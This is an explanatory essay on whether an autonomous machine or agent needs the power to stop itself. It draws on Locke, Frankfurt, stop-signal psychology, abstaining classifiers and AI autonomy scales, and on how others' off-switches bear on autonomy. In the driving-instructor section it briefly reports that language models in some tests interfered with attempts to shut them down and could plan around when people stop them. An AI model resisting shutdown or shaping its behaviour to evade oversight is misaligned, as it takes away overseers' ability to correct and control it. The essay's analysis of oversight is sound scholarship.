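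Another option is to restrict which programs may run. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof always ends, even though no algorithm can find a proof for every correct program. Some harmless programs would not qualify because nobody could prove them harmless, and their programmers would have to write them differently. That seems a reasonable demand for a system that operates railway switches or weapons.

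A mechanism for halting a program has to work when the program does not, so engineers often use a watchdog timer, a counter that runs independently of the program it monitors. In a common design, the program has to reset the timer at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the timer runs out, and the hardware restarts the computer or shuts off whatever the computer was controlling.

NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a mission that ended when a spacecraft's thrusters kept firing after they should have shut down. Engineers had found a defective countdown timer in the software and written a patch, but the update they sent to the spacecraft omitted it. The project had also planned an independent watchdog timer but, short of resources, never implemented it. The abstract does not name the spacecraft, but the events closely resemble the loss of Clementine,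 a probe that mapped the Moon in 1994 and then set off for an asteroid. According to NASA, a computer problem on 7 May made one of its thrusters fire until the propellant ran out, which left the probe tumbling out of control. The National Academies add that the failure prevented a planned test of autonomous navigation at the asteroid. A timer that closed the valve after the longest planned burn would have prevented a loss of this kind, without anyone having to predict the behaviour of arbitrary programs.

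Whether a watchdog's stop is self-initiated or external depends on where one draws the boundary of the machine. The watchdog is separate from the control program it halts, but both are part of the spacecraft, so mission control sees a spacecraft that has stopped itself.

A watchdog timer detects only a missed deadline, so it will not trip if a program does the wrong thing on time or gets stuck in a loop that includes the instruction to reset the timer. A limit applies only to the process it counts. A coding agent that has used up its permitted steps will stop, but a server it started may keep running. To halt the server too, the limit has to cover every process the agent started, or somebody has to keep a list of those processes.

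## Is the power to stop one's own action part of acting autonomously?

The power to stop one's own action may be necessary for acting autonomously, even if it is not enough. A loom that stops when a thread breaks has this power, which many more sophisticated machines lack, but few people would call the loom autonomous in any rich sense. Philosophers have argued about the question since the seventeenth century, mostly in relation to people, and psychologists have more recently measured how late a person can cancel a movement.

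### Locke on suspending desire

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke defined liberty as the power to do an action or refrain from it, whichever one wills. In his example, somebody carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes, enjoys the company and stays voluntarily, but he is not free, because he could not leave if he wanted to.

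By the same definition, a man walks freely only if he could stop. The power to halt is therefore half of what Locke means by liberty. He later added a more ambitious power in response to a criticism.

Locke first held that the will follows whatever appears to be the greater good. His friend William Molyneux objected in 1692 that this made every sin a mistake of the understanding, and that it seemed harsh to damn a man for understanding no better than he does. In the second edition, Locke argued instead that uneasiness, meaning pain or the discomfort of lacking something, moves the will, and that the most pressing uneasiness ordinarily determines it. But the mind has in most cases "a power to suspend the execution and satisfaction of any of its desires". While a desire is suspended, a person can examine its object and weigh it against other things he wants. Locke described this as "standing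 still, where we are not sufficiently assured of the way". He held that people who do wrong are to blame because they could have paused to examine their desires and did not.

Locke called the power to suspend desire "the source of all liberty", and his interpreters disagree about how literally to take him. Leisinger (2021), in *Liberty and Suspension in Locke's Essay*, reads him almost literally. A kleptomaniac who steals a necklace could have left it in the shop if she had willed to, so she passes the two-way test, but her will to steal comes from a compulsion she cannot suspend. Leisinger argues that Locke would not count her as free. On this reading, liberty also requires that the agent's own judgment determines her will and that she can suspend and examine her desires. Locke left these conditions out of his definition because he was writing about ordinary adults and assumed they met them.

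The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* defends the more usual view, that the power to suspend action makes liberty worth having but is not a condition of it. The point of liberty is to reach happiness, and a creature that acted on every pressing desire would seldom reach it, but could still do as it willed. Locke also wrote that the power to suspend improves freedom, which suggests that a creature can have some freedom without that power.

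Leisinger concedes that God, the angels or a perfect sage would not need to suspend any desire, because their desires would already agree with reason. The power is necessary in practice, most of the time, for beings whose hunger and habits distort their judgment. This concession brings the two readings closer, because both sides can accept that the need to pause comes from the agent's fallibility, even though they still disagree about the kleptomaniac. This matters for machines, which are also fallible, though for other reasons.

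### Suspending an action and stopping one

Locke's power to suspend applies to starting a process more than to halting one. He describes a walking man whom somebody asks to stop. Locke argues that the man can't leave the matter open, because he will either continue or stop, and either way he will have willed what he does. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of this passage, a process such as walking needs a volition to keep it going, so a person can suspend his will about a walk he might take tomorrow but not about the walk he is taking now. Suspension therefore resembles a machine holding off on starting a process. The walker's ability to stop comes from the original two-way power.

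Gottfried Leibniz objected to a more general version of this argument, which holds that a person who considers an action must will either to do it or not to do it. He pointed out that people often put off a decision, and the action then doesn't happen, though no one has willed against it. His example was the judges of ancient Athens who adjourned a difficult case for a hundred years. Similarly, a machine can halt without exercising a power to stop, as when a computer freezes and no longer does anything useful.

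If a person suspends a desire at will, then by Locke's account the most pressing uneasiness should ordinarily determine that will too. A drinker suspends his thirst only if his wish to pause is stronger. To be free in pausing, it seems, he would also have to be able to suspend the wish to pause, and then the wish behind that one. Locke himself wrote that people who question whether a man is free to will "must suppose one Will to determine the Acts of another", and so on without end.

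Many interpreters think Locke was arguing that nobody is free to will. The Stanford Encyclopedia supports another interpretation, on which willing to will something is simply willing it, so there is no second will to explain and no regress. Something must still explain why one drinker pauses and another does not.

The regress refutes only the view that an agent must be able to stop every one of its own acts, including its acts of stopping, and nobody has to hold that view. A person may be freer for being able to pause before acting, even if the pausing itself comes from temperament or training. In a machine, too, the chain has to end somewhere. For example, a watchdog timer can halt a program without needing another mechanism to halt the timer. But if the power to stop ultimately depends on a mechanism that the agent does not control, then having that mechanism cannot be what makes the agent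 autonomous. In Locke's account, the agent's freedom comes mostly from the examination that the pause allows.

### The coasting driver

Nearly three centuries later, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the ability to intervene a more basic role. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he argued against the view that a movement counts as an action if the right beliefs and desires cause it, because those same causes can produce an accident. In an example from Donald Davidson, a climber wants to let go of the rope that holds another man, and the thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. His desire to let go caused his grip to loosen, but the loosening was not an action.

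Frankfurt proposed that people act when they guide their movements as they happen. He imagined a driver coasting downhill who likes the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt held that the driver still guides the car's movement because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and is in a position to do so more or less effectively. He would not be prepared if he fell asleep, or able to intervene if the steering and brakes failed.

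What somebody is doing now can therefore depend on an ability they are not using. A robotaxi that drives for an hour without meeting an obstacle may make the same movements as a vehicle on a fixed course. But the robotaxi would have responded if a pedestrian had appeared, so by Frankfurt's standard its movement was under guidance throughout.

But guidance need not include a power to halt. A child on a sledge without brakes can steer round trees but cannot stop. The power to halt can also exist without guidance, as when a train passenger can reach the emergency brake. Frankfurt's coasting driver could presumably both steer and stop. His general definition mentions only adjustments that compensate for interference and tend to ensure that the behaviour "is accomplished". Someone could be good at making such adjustments but unable to abandon the behaviour. Frankfurt also distinguished movements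 guided by the agent from those guided by some mechanism that is not the agent, such as the adjustment of a pupil to light, which isn't something the person does.

### Jones and Black

Frankfurt also made the best-known argument on the other side. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), he argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have acted differently.

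In one thought experiment, a man called Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Black would rather not reveal his involvement, so he waits to see what Jones will decide. He can predict the decision because, for instance, Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide against killing Smith, Black will manipulate Jones's brain and nerves to make him decide to do it and carry it out. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he could not have avoided killing Smith.

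This example is about responsibility, but it also applies to autonomy. Jones wanted to kill Smith, decided to do it, and did. Black's unused power does not seem to make the act any less Jones's own. If it does not, an agent can act autonomously without being able to refrain or stop, provided that it acts on its own reasons.

Jones is in much the same position as Locke's man in the locked room, who stays because he likes the company but could not have left. Locke said the man was not free, and Frankfurt said Jones was responsible. Both can be right, since a person can act for his own reasons without having any alternative. Whether such a person is autonomous depends on whether "autonomous" refers to the source of the action or to the options he had.

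### Do Frankfurt's two papers conflict?

In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci argues that nobody can accept both Frankfurt's 1969 paper and his 1978 paper. The 1969 example shows that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith only if Jones kills Smith whether or not Black intervenes. If Black intervenes, he controls Jones's brain and nerves, and Jones cannot prevent, adjust or inhibit what his body does. On the 1978 account, Jones is then not acting, because he does not guide these movements. If anybody kills Smith, it is Black, who uses Jones much as a policeman uses a baton. Jones therefore kills Smith only if Black does not intervene, so Frankfurt has not shown that Jones could not have avoided killing him.

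Di Nucci concedes that failing to kill someone is not the same as avoiding it. Jones avoided killing Smith only if the outcome was up to him. Di Nucci argues that it was, because Black intervenes only when Jones is about to decide against the killing, and without Black, Jones would not have killed Smith either. On this argument, it makes no difference that Black relies on an involuntary twitch, because the twitch explains why Black steps in but not why Jones is not a killer.

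One might reply that Black could intervene more lightly, changing only Jones's decision and leaving him to load the gun and find Smith, as a passenger might grab the wheel to catch a motorway exit and then let the driver carry on. Jones would then guide most of what followed. Di Nucci answers that Jones was about to decide otherwise and would return to his original plan once he regained control. Black would have to keep correcting him, which amounts to taking over.

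That answer assumes that Jones's original inclination survives the intervention. If Black instead gave Jones a lasting intention to kill Smith, Jones would not turn back and Black would not have to keep correcting him. Jones would plan the killing, steady his hand and correct his own mistakes. Frankfurt insists in the 1978 paper that the guidance of movements is "not a matter of their antecedents", so it should not matter to him where the intention came from. On this version, Jones does act when Black intervenes, and the two papers are consistent. Di Nucci's reading fits Frankfurt's description of forces running along Jones's nerves rather better, so he has found a real conflict in the example as Frankfurt wrote it, but a defender of Frankfurt can repair the example by changing it in this way.

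Even if Di Nucci is right about the counterfactual case, it is not obvious that much follows for the actual one. The alternative he finds for Jones is very slight, since Black would have taken over Jones's body when Jones was about to decide against the killing. Few people who blame Jones for the murder do so because he had that alternative.

The case in which Black does nothing reveals more about the power to stop. Suppose Black keeps watching until Smith is dead, ready to intervene if Jones has second thoughts. Jones can correct his aim if someone jostles him, but he cannot call off the killing. If guidance included the power to call it off, Jones would not be guiding his own movements, and by the 1978 account he would not be acting, even though nobody has touched him. That is very hard to believe. If guidance requires only the ability to keep an action on course, Jones has it, and the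 1978 account allows for actions that the agent cannot abandon. Di Nucci remarks in a footnote that Black seems to take part even when he does nothing, since he keeps the ability to intervene, which raises the separate matter of override by others.

### How late can a person cancel a movement?

Philosophers can stipulate that Jones is unable to stop. In ordinary people, the ability to stop disappears at a time that psychologists can estimate.

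Much of this research responds to Benjamin Libet, a neuroscientist who studied the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that precedes a voluntary movement. Some people took his experiments to show that the brain starts an action before the person consciously decides on it, and that free will is therefore an illusion. Libet still saw some room for free will. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, he held that a conscious veto can stop the readiness potential from leading to an act. For example, someone who feels an urge to hit another person can suppress the urge even if he did not consciously produce it.

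Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the experiment, participants played a game against a computer. After a green light came on, they waited about two seconds and could then press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light signaled them to stop. At first the red light came on at random. The experimenters trained a program on brain recordings from this phase to detect the readiness potential, and the program then turned on the red light when it predicted a movement.

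Participants could often cancel a movement that the program had correctly predicted. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* puts the "point of no return" at around 200 milliseconds before the movement begins. Participants could hold back if the red light came before that point, even though the readiness potential had already started, but they could not avoid moving if it came later. According to *Probing for Intentions*, Matsuhashi and Hallett had earlier put the point at about 130 milliseconds, using a different method.

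These results support Libet's claim that the readiness potential does not commit a person to moving. They do not show that a person can cancel an action unprompted, because the red light signalled when to stop. They also do not show that the veto is independent of the brain activity it cancels. *Predict or classify* includes a veto in its model, but it rejects Libet's picture of a conscious mind controlling the brain from outside and assumes that particular brain networks carry out the veto. If unconscious preparation made a movement unfree, it would presumably make the veto unfree too, which is a version of Locke's regress.

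Pressing a button at an arbitrary moment also may not be a good model of free choice. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments in which the readiness potential did not appear before more deliberate choices. It also notes that doing the right thing sometimes requires taking action, which a person who could only suppress urges would be unable to do.

*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* draws a practical warning from the 200 milliseconds. A machine that reads the readiness potential could act before its user has moved, which would save time but remove the period in which the user might have reconsidered. The point of no return also varies from one movement to the next, and it may be impossible to tell in a single case whether it has passed. The review concludes that the readiness potential should not be used to trigger any critical action.

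### A race between going and stopping

Logan and Cowan's race model explains why stopping sometimes works and sometimes fails. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* describes the usual task, in which a participant presses the left or right button according to the direction of an arrow. On a minority of trials, a signal such as a tone follows the arrow after a short delay, and the participant has to try not to press. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* compares this to a race between a "go runner", started by the arrow, and a "stop runner", started by the tone. The participant presses the button if the go runner finishes first and doesn't press it if the stop runner does.

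Nobody can observe the stop runner finishing, since a successful stop produces nothing to time. *Stopping eyes and hands* explains how to infer it. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a participant's ordinary reaction times are spread evenly between 400 and 600 milliseconds after the arrow. When the tone comes 250 milliseconds after the arrow, she still presses the button in 40% of trials. These should be the trials in which she would have been fastest, and the fastest 40% of her reactions take less than 480 milliseconds. The stop runner must therefore finish at about 480 milliseconds. It started at 250, so stopping takes her

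480 − 250 = 230 milliseconds.

This figure predicts what will happen at other delays.

| Tone after the arrow | Stop runner finishes | Movements that go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 380 ms | 0% |
| 250 ms | 480 ms | 40% |
| 300 ms | 530 ms | 65% |
| 370 ms | 600 ms | 100% |

The tone can stop a movement only if it sounds at least 230 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. On this model, the point of no return comes before the movement by exactly the time that stopping takes. It need not be a moment when the brain commits to moving.

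The calculation assumes that the stopping time is constant. According to *Stopping eyes and hands*, this is unlikely to be strictly true, although the estimates are stable under most conditions. The calculation also assumes that the processes that start and stop an action are independent, so that neither slows the other, and some researchers are developing versions without that assumption. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* found that people could sometimes stop a response that had partly begun. Participants rested their hands on force sensors, and some began to release the pressure and then held on. Once the force had dropped below a certain level, the movement always followed.

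A person can no longer cancel a movement in roughly the last fifth of a second before it begins. If autonomy required being able to stop at every moment, no one could press a button autonomously. A requirement that people can meet must therefore apply to the action as a whole, or to a stage when they can still stop.

### Machines that stop themselves

The power to stop oneself is not sufficient for autonomy. A household circuit breaker cuts the supply without anybody's help when it detects an excessive current, but it is not an autonomous agent. The same is true of the loom. Each device has one response to one condition, and it chose neither the response nor the condition. Their stops are self-initiated only in the thin sense that the halt starts inside the machine.

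Machines that halt themselves lack anything like the examination Locke describes. A tripped circuit breaker does not use the pause to check whether a fault or a kettle caused the surge. A reinforcement-learning agent that drops an option when choosing again has a higher expected value comes somewhat closer, because it compares continuing with its alternatives. But it compares them using a reward that somebody else defined, so it is still far from acting on principles it has adopted for reasons. The power to stop contributes more to autonomy when the machine relies more on its own assessment in using it.

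It is harder to settle whether acting autonomously requires the power to stop the action. An automated launcher might select a target, work out the angle and fire an unguided shell that nothing can recall. The shell is not autonomous, since it only falls along a curve, but the launcher chose when and how to fire. Its inability to bring the shell back does not make that choice any less its own. Similarly, a woman who drops a letter into a postbox cannot get it back, but she still acts autonomously in posting it. The launcher's action ends when the shell leaves the barrel, and the shell's flight is a consequence of that action rather than part of it.

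Suppose instead that the launcher selects its target and then runs a ten-second countdown that nothing can interrupt. Four seconds in, its sensors detect a bus crossing the line of fire. The launcher still chose its means, so it has operational autonomy by the usual definitions. But for the remaining six seconds it carries out a procedure that its own information no longer supports, and is hardly different from a factory arm welding a part that has slipped out of place.

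Whether acting autonomously requires the power to stop depends on how long the process lasts. In the last 200 milliseconds before a person moves, little is likely to happen that would change her mind, and she could hardly take it in if it did. Much more can happen in six seconds, and more still in the hours that a coding agent may spend on a task. The longer a process runs and the more its surroundings change, the less one can say that an agent without the power to stop is still acting on its own assessment. Like Leisinger's sage, a launcher whose first judgment always remained correct would not need this power, but no engineer can build such a launcher.

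An agent can choose its means as it goes along without having the power to halt. A robot vacuum cleaner that changes direction whenever it meets a chair, but can never stand still, does this all day. Like a child on a sledge, it can steer but not stop. It could do its job for years before its owner noticed the limitation, when it ran over a mess and spread it across the carpet.

By the Kantian standard, it is much harder for an agent to be autonomous without the power to stop. An agent that acts on reasons will sometimes find a reason to stop. If it recognises that reason and goes on regardless, its reasons no longer govern what it does. Jones seems to be an exception only because he never has second thoughts. If he had them, Black would step in, and from then on the killing would not be Jones's own act.

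### When is a stop the machine's own?

The circuit breaker's stop originates inside the device, but that seems a poor reason to credit the device with it. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, offers a more precise way to decide which stops to credit to a machine. She discusses classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as malignant or benign tumours. Some can also abstain, in effect answering "I do not know". This is useful in medicine, where a doctor would rather know that a case is doubtful than receive a confident wrong answer.

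In what Schuster calls an attached system, a separate component handles abstention. It may come before the classifier and reject unsuitable inputs, such as a picture of a cat submitted to a program that identifies dog breeds. Or it may come after the classifier and withhold any answer whose certainty falls below a threshold. In a merged system, abstaining is one of the outputs the classifier learns to choose. Developers can label some training examples "abstention", or they can keep the labels unchanged and change the penalties used in training.

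Changing the penalties works as follows. During training, a correct answer costs the classifier 0, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs some amount *α* in between. If the most likely answer has probability *p*, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. It is therefore better to abstain whenever

*p* < 1 − *α*.

With *α* = 0.2, the classifier should abstain unless it is at least 80% certain. If a tumour has a 70% probability of being malignant, calling it malignant has an expected loss of 0.3, while abstaining has a loss of 0.2. At 90%, the expected loss of the answer falls to 0.1, so the classifier should give it. With two possible answers, *α* has to be below 0.5, because otherwise a random guess would be at least as good as abstaining.

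Schuster takes two minimal conditions for autonomy from the literature: programmers must not have fully specified how the system gets from input to output, and the system must have learned some of this itself. She applies these conditions to the ability to abstain rather than to the system as a whole. Attached systems usually fail because, although the classifier learned to classify, a programmer specified when it should withhold an answer. Merged systems pass because they learn which features of an input should lead them to abstain. Schuster claims only that merged systems meet this minimal standard and are as autonomous in abstaining as in classifying, not that they abstain autonomously.

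She describes an experiment that shows what such learning can look like. Thulasidasan and colleagues gave the training images of monkeys random labels, so that the labels provided no useful information about monkeys. They labelled none of the images "abstention", but the trained classifier still abstained on monkeys, and a map of the image areas that had influenced it highlighted typical monkey features. In a second test, they randomised the labels of 10% of all images and added a smudge to each of these. The classifier learned to abstain on smudged images, again without being told what to abstain on.

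A component that rejects inputs beforehand stops the classifier before it starts. One that withholds a finished answer vetoes an output the classifier has already selected. A merged system has no selected output to cancel, because abstaining is part of the selection. Libet looked for freedom in a veto that arrives after the impulse, but by Schuster's standard such a veto is less the system's own than a decision not to answer in the first place. She argues that an attached component addresses a different question from the classifier. The classifier identifies the dog's breed, while the component assesses whether the answer is certain enough.

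The difference between the two designs may be smaller than this suggests. An attached system with accurate probabilities and a threshold of 80% will abstain on exactly the same inputs as a merged system that has learned perfectly with *α* = 0.2. A programmer chose the threshold in one and the penalty in the other, so neither system set its own standard of certainty. Some attached systems also learn their threshold. Any difference in autonomy between the two systems' stops would have to come from how the systems came to make them, which an outside observer could not detect.

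The distinction also depends on where one draws the boundary of the machine, as it did with the watchdog timer. Schuster suggests that the classifier and an attached component could count as two systems, in which case one stops the other. A hospital that buys both in a single box would see them as one system that abstains.

Schuster's distinction is still useful for machines that move. Suppose a factory arm stops whenever somebody breaks a beam of light. A technician fitted the beam, and the arm's program has no part in deciding when to stop. Another arm might learn from thousands of spoiled welds to recognise a slipping part and stop. This stop depends on what the arm has learned about its task, so there is more reason to call it the arm's own. Schuster thinks developers should prefer merged systems, partly because they can explain an abstention by pointing to features of the input. For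 a safety stop, a separate system may well be preferable, because the light beam would still work if what the arm had learned were wrong. A sensible factory would therefore keep the beam on both arms.

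## Is a machine still autonomous if somebody else can stop it?

Almost every machine that people call autonomous has an external stop, such as a red button, a remote command, or a contract the customer can cancel. People disagree about whether this makes the machine less autonomous. Some hold that an agent is not self-governing if another party could stop it, even if that party never does. Others think a stop nobody uses makes no difference to autonomy, and many engineers treat autonomy as a matter of degree.

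### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known argument that an unused power can take away freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices on an arbitrary basis, which he called freedom as non-domination. He opposed the view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. On that view, a slave is free if the master is kind, lazy or easily charmed and never gives an order the slave would resent. But the master could start interfering at any time, so the slave watches the master's moods and flatters him.

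A proposal from an online forum similarly holds that an agent loses its autonomy once others can decide to stop it. This goes further than Pettit, who is concerned only with arbitrary power. For him, a power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests of the person it affects. In one of his examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. If he begs for the key that evening and she refuses, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is acting on terms he set. The forum's rule would deny autonomy to the drinker and to anyone else whom the police or a stronger neighbour could stop. Since that includes everyone, the rule cannot be what people mean by autonomy.

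Pettit's own version is harder to apply to machines. A robotaxi probably has no interests that its control room could ignore, and if it has none, calling it dominated means little more than that it has an owner. Pettit was also writing about freedom, which concerns a person's standing among other people, whereas most definitions of machine autonomy describe how a machine works. But he connected freedom with self-mastery, which he considered a richer ideal that people could hardly attain without non-domination. Anyone who means autonomy in the Kantian sense, and thinks a machine might one day have it, therefore has a reason to ask who may switch that machine off and on what grounds.

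### Withdrawing permission and switching off

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) makes an AI agent's autonomy depend on other people's authority over it, without assuming that machines have interests. It classifies an agent as delegated if someone holds a mandate over it and autonomous if no one does. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on a principal's behalf, which the principal created and can revoke. The classification doesn't depend on where the agent's goals came from or how well it works alone.

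A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous on this account, while a coding agent that carries out a developer's task is delegated. The usual "autonomous" car is also delegated, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A thermostat's temperature setting is a minimal mandate, but Ferreira considers a thermostat too simple to be an agent and calls it a delegated system. Under these definitions, "delegated autonomy" would be a contradiction.

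Ferreira distinguishes an off-switch from a mandate. Revoking a mandate ends the agent's authority to act for the principal, whereas shutting the agent down ends its operation. The power to shut it down belongs to the owner, who keeps it running and may be someone other than the principal. Suppose a firm uses a purchasing agent that runs on a vendor's computers. If the firm withdraws its permission, the agent may no longer buy anything in the firm's name, but the program can still run. If the vendor switches off the computers, the agent stops buying, even though the firm never withdrew its permission.

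The separation helps establish who is responsible. The principal answers for what the agent does while a mandate is in force, and otherwise the owner does. The separation also allows Ferreira to require that every agent, including an autonomous one, have an identifiable owner who can shut it down. Ferreira therefore only partly agrees that a standing power to stop an agent removes its autonomy, holding that an agent with an off-switch is still autonomous unless someone also retains authority over what it does.

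This line is hard to maintain if the owner uses the switch as a threat. An owner who tells an agent to drop a project or be shut down has recorded no mandate, but an agent that takes the threat into account will obey. Ferreira could reply that the owner has now become a principal. But the owner could have made the threat at any time, and by Pettit's reasoning that ability already put the agent in the owner's power.

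Ferreira's definition also has an odd result when a mandate ends. Suppose a customer cancels a coding agent's only task, but a fault keeps the agent working. Under the definition, the agent became autonomous when the customer withdrew permission, because no mandate was in force any more. Many people would say it was out of control, and perhaps also autonomous. But the program itself has not changed, so "autonomous" here describes the lack of a mandate rather than an ability. Ferreira's paper reports no experiments, so the case for its classification rests on its usefulness. The classification helps in working out who must answer for an agent, but is much less useful for predicting what the agent will do if left alone.

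### The driving instructor

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza support the opposite answer, that an override does not affect autonomy if nobody uses it. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they imagine Sally driving a driving-school car with dual controls. She turns right, and the instructor beside her does nothing. If she had been about to go any other way, he would have used his own controls to make the car turn right. Sally steered the car even though she could not have made it go anywhere else.

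In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, Sally has guidance control of the car but not regulative control. Regulative control is the power to bring about one outcome or another. Guidance control requires that the movement actually come from a mechanism that is the agent's own and responds to reasons. Whether it responds to reasons depends on what the same mechanism would have done in other circumstances. If Sally had seen a child in the road on the right, her usual way of driving would have led her to steer left. The instructor would have prevented her, but his intervention would then have produced the turn, so the turn would not be evidence of how she drives. The reasoning is the same as in Frankfurt's case of Jones and Black.

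Suppose a robotaxi with a remote stop drives for an hour, brakes for a cyclist and changes lanes to pass a lorry, while nobody in the control room touches anything. Its own planning produces all these movements. An identical taxi with a broken remote stop would drive the same way, and it would be strange to call that taxi more autonomous because of the fault.

Fischer and Ravizza examine what actually produced the behaviour and disregard any device that could have intervened but did not. This method carries over to machines, but some of their theory does not, because they were writing about moral responsibility. They hold that a mechanism is an agent's own only if the agent sees herself as the source of what she does and as a fair target for praise and blame, and a robotaxi does not see itself in either way.

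This works only if the device had no influence. If Sally turns right because she knows her instructor is strict, his controls have affected her driving even though he never used them, much as the master's unused power affects the slave. An ordinary robotaxi doesn't plan around its control room, but a language-model agent may have information about when people will stop it and adjust its behaviour accordingly. In some tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. To show that an override left such an agent's autonomy intact, one would have to show that the agent would have made the same choices without the override.

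On Frankfurt's own account of guidance, the instructor and Sally both guide the car, because the instructor, like the coasting driver, is prepared and able to intervene. An employee who watches a single robotaxi with a finger on the stop button would likewise share in guiding it. An employee who watches thirty could hardly intervene effectively in any one of them, so those taxis would be driving more on their own, even though each has the same remote stop.

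Pettit can accept most of this, because Sally can steer the car and still be at the instructor's mercy. Fischer and Ravizza's argument concerns where an action comes from, while Pettit's concerns who has power over the agent. Operational autonomy is about how the machine carries out its task, so Fischer and Ravizza's approach suits it better.

### From approval to veto

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten levels at which a person and a computer can share decisions. At the lowest level, the person makes all the decisions and the computer only carries them out. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options or recommends one of them. The question of stopping the computer arises from level 5 on.

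| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves | The action does not happen |
| 6 | Chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person what it did | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | The action goes ahead, and the person may not know |
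| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | The action goes ahead, and the person may not know |
| 10 | Decides whether to act at all, and whether to tell the person | The computer decides |

The veto appears at level 6. An attentive person can prevent the same actions at levels 5 and 6, so the difference matters mainly when the person is busy or asleep, because a computer at level 5 will wait while one at level 6 will go ahead. A veto is also useful only if the person has enough time to decide whether to use it. If a person has two seconds to veto a decision that takes a minute to understand, the computer is effectively at level 7.

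Above level 6, the levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale differ mostly in what the computer tells the person. The scale does not specify whether someone can halt the computer partway through an action, so a machine at level 7 or even level 10 might still have a stop button.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a newer scale based on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treat it as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. To illustrate, at every level they ask the same agent, with the same model and tools, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

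At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans the work and asks for advice, and the user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take control. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent asks for help only when it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise affect what it does.

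At the top of this scale, the user's only remaining control is thus a full stop. Feng and colleagues write that a level 5 agent "comes with no means for" user involvement, which, read strictly, is inconsistent with the off-switch. They evidently don't count shutting an agent down as involvement in its work. That seems reasonable, since a shutdown affects whether the work continues, not how the agent does it.

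Their proposed test of autonomy also leaves out the off-switch. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds more user involvement in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement the agent needs to reach that rate determines its level. The agent never needs anyone to press an off-switch to succeed, so it would get the same level with or without one.

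*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts its scale of autonomy from the levels of driving automation. The scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it can perform all tasks "without oversight or control". At A.2 the principal must be ready to take over at any time, and at A.3 the system needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 the system can do everything by itself in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for other circumstances.

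Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that full autonomy means the principal loses control, so they consider it undesirable unless the system is contained, aligned and limited in its capabilities. But that loss does not follow from their definition of full autonomy (A.5), which makes control unnecessary rather than impossible. An agent that can do every task alone but has a working off-switch belongs at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. It reaches A.5 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale if judged by what it can do, but falls short if judged by whether anybody controls it.

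These scales show that people can be involved in a machine's work to many degrees. They give less support to the idea that an off-switch lowers a machine's autonomy, because machines at nearly every level can have one. An emergency stop that nobody uses doesn't reduce what the machine does on its own, whereas requiring a person to approve each step does.

### How rules treat a machine that someone can stop

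Regulators have to decide whether their rules for autonomous machines also cover supervised ones. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, classifies a weapon by who selects its targets, whether or not an operator can override it. According to the text quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon is one that can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" after somebody has activated it. The category covers operator-supervised weapons, which are designed so that an operator can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

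This choice has a practical reason. If an override made a weapon non-autonomous, a manufacturer could avoid the rules for autonomous weapons by adding an override button. The definition has also changed little. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the 2023 version kept the 2012 definition but dropped the word "human" before "operator".

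The directive still requires weapons that can stop. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) writes that one of the directive's purposes is for these weapons to "allow for termination". Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must also end the engagement by itself or request further input from an operator. The department therefore expects some of the weapons it calls autonomous to have both an external stop and the ability to stop themselves.

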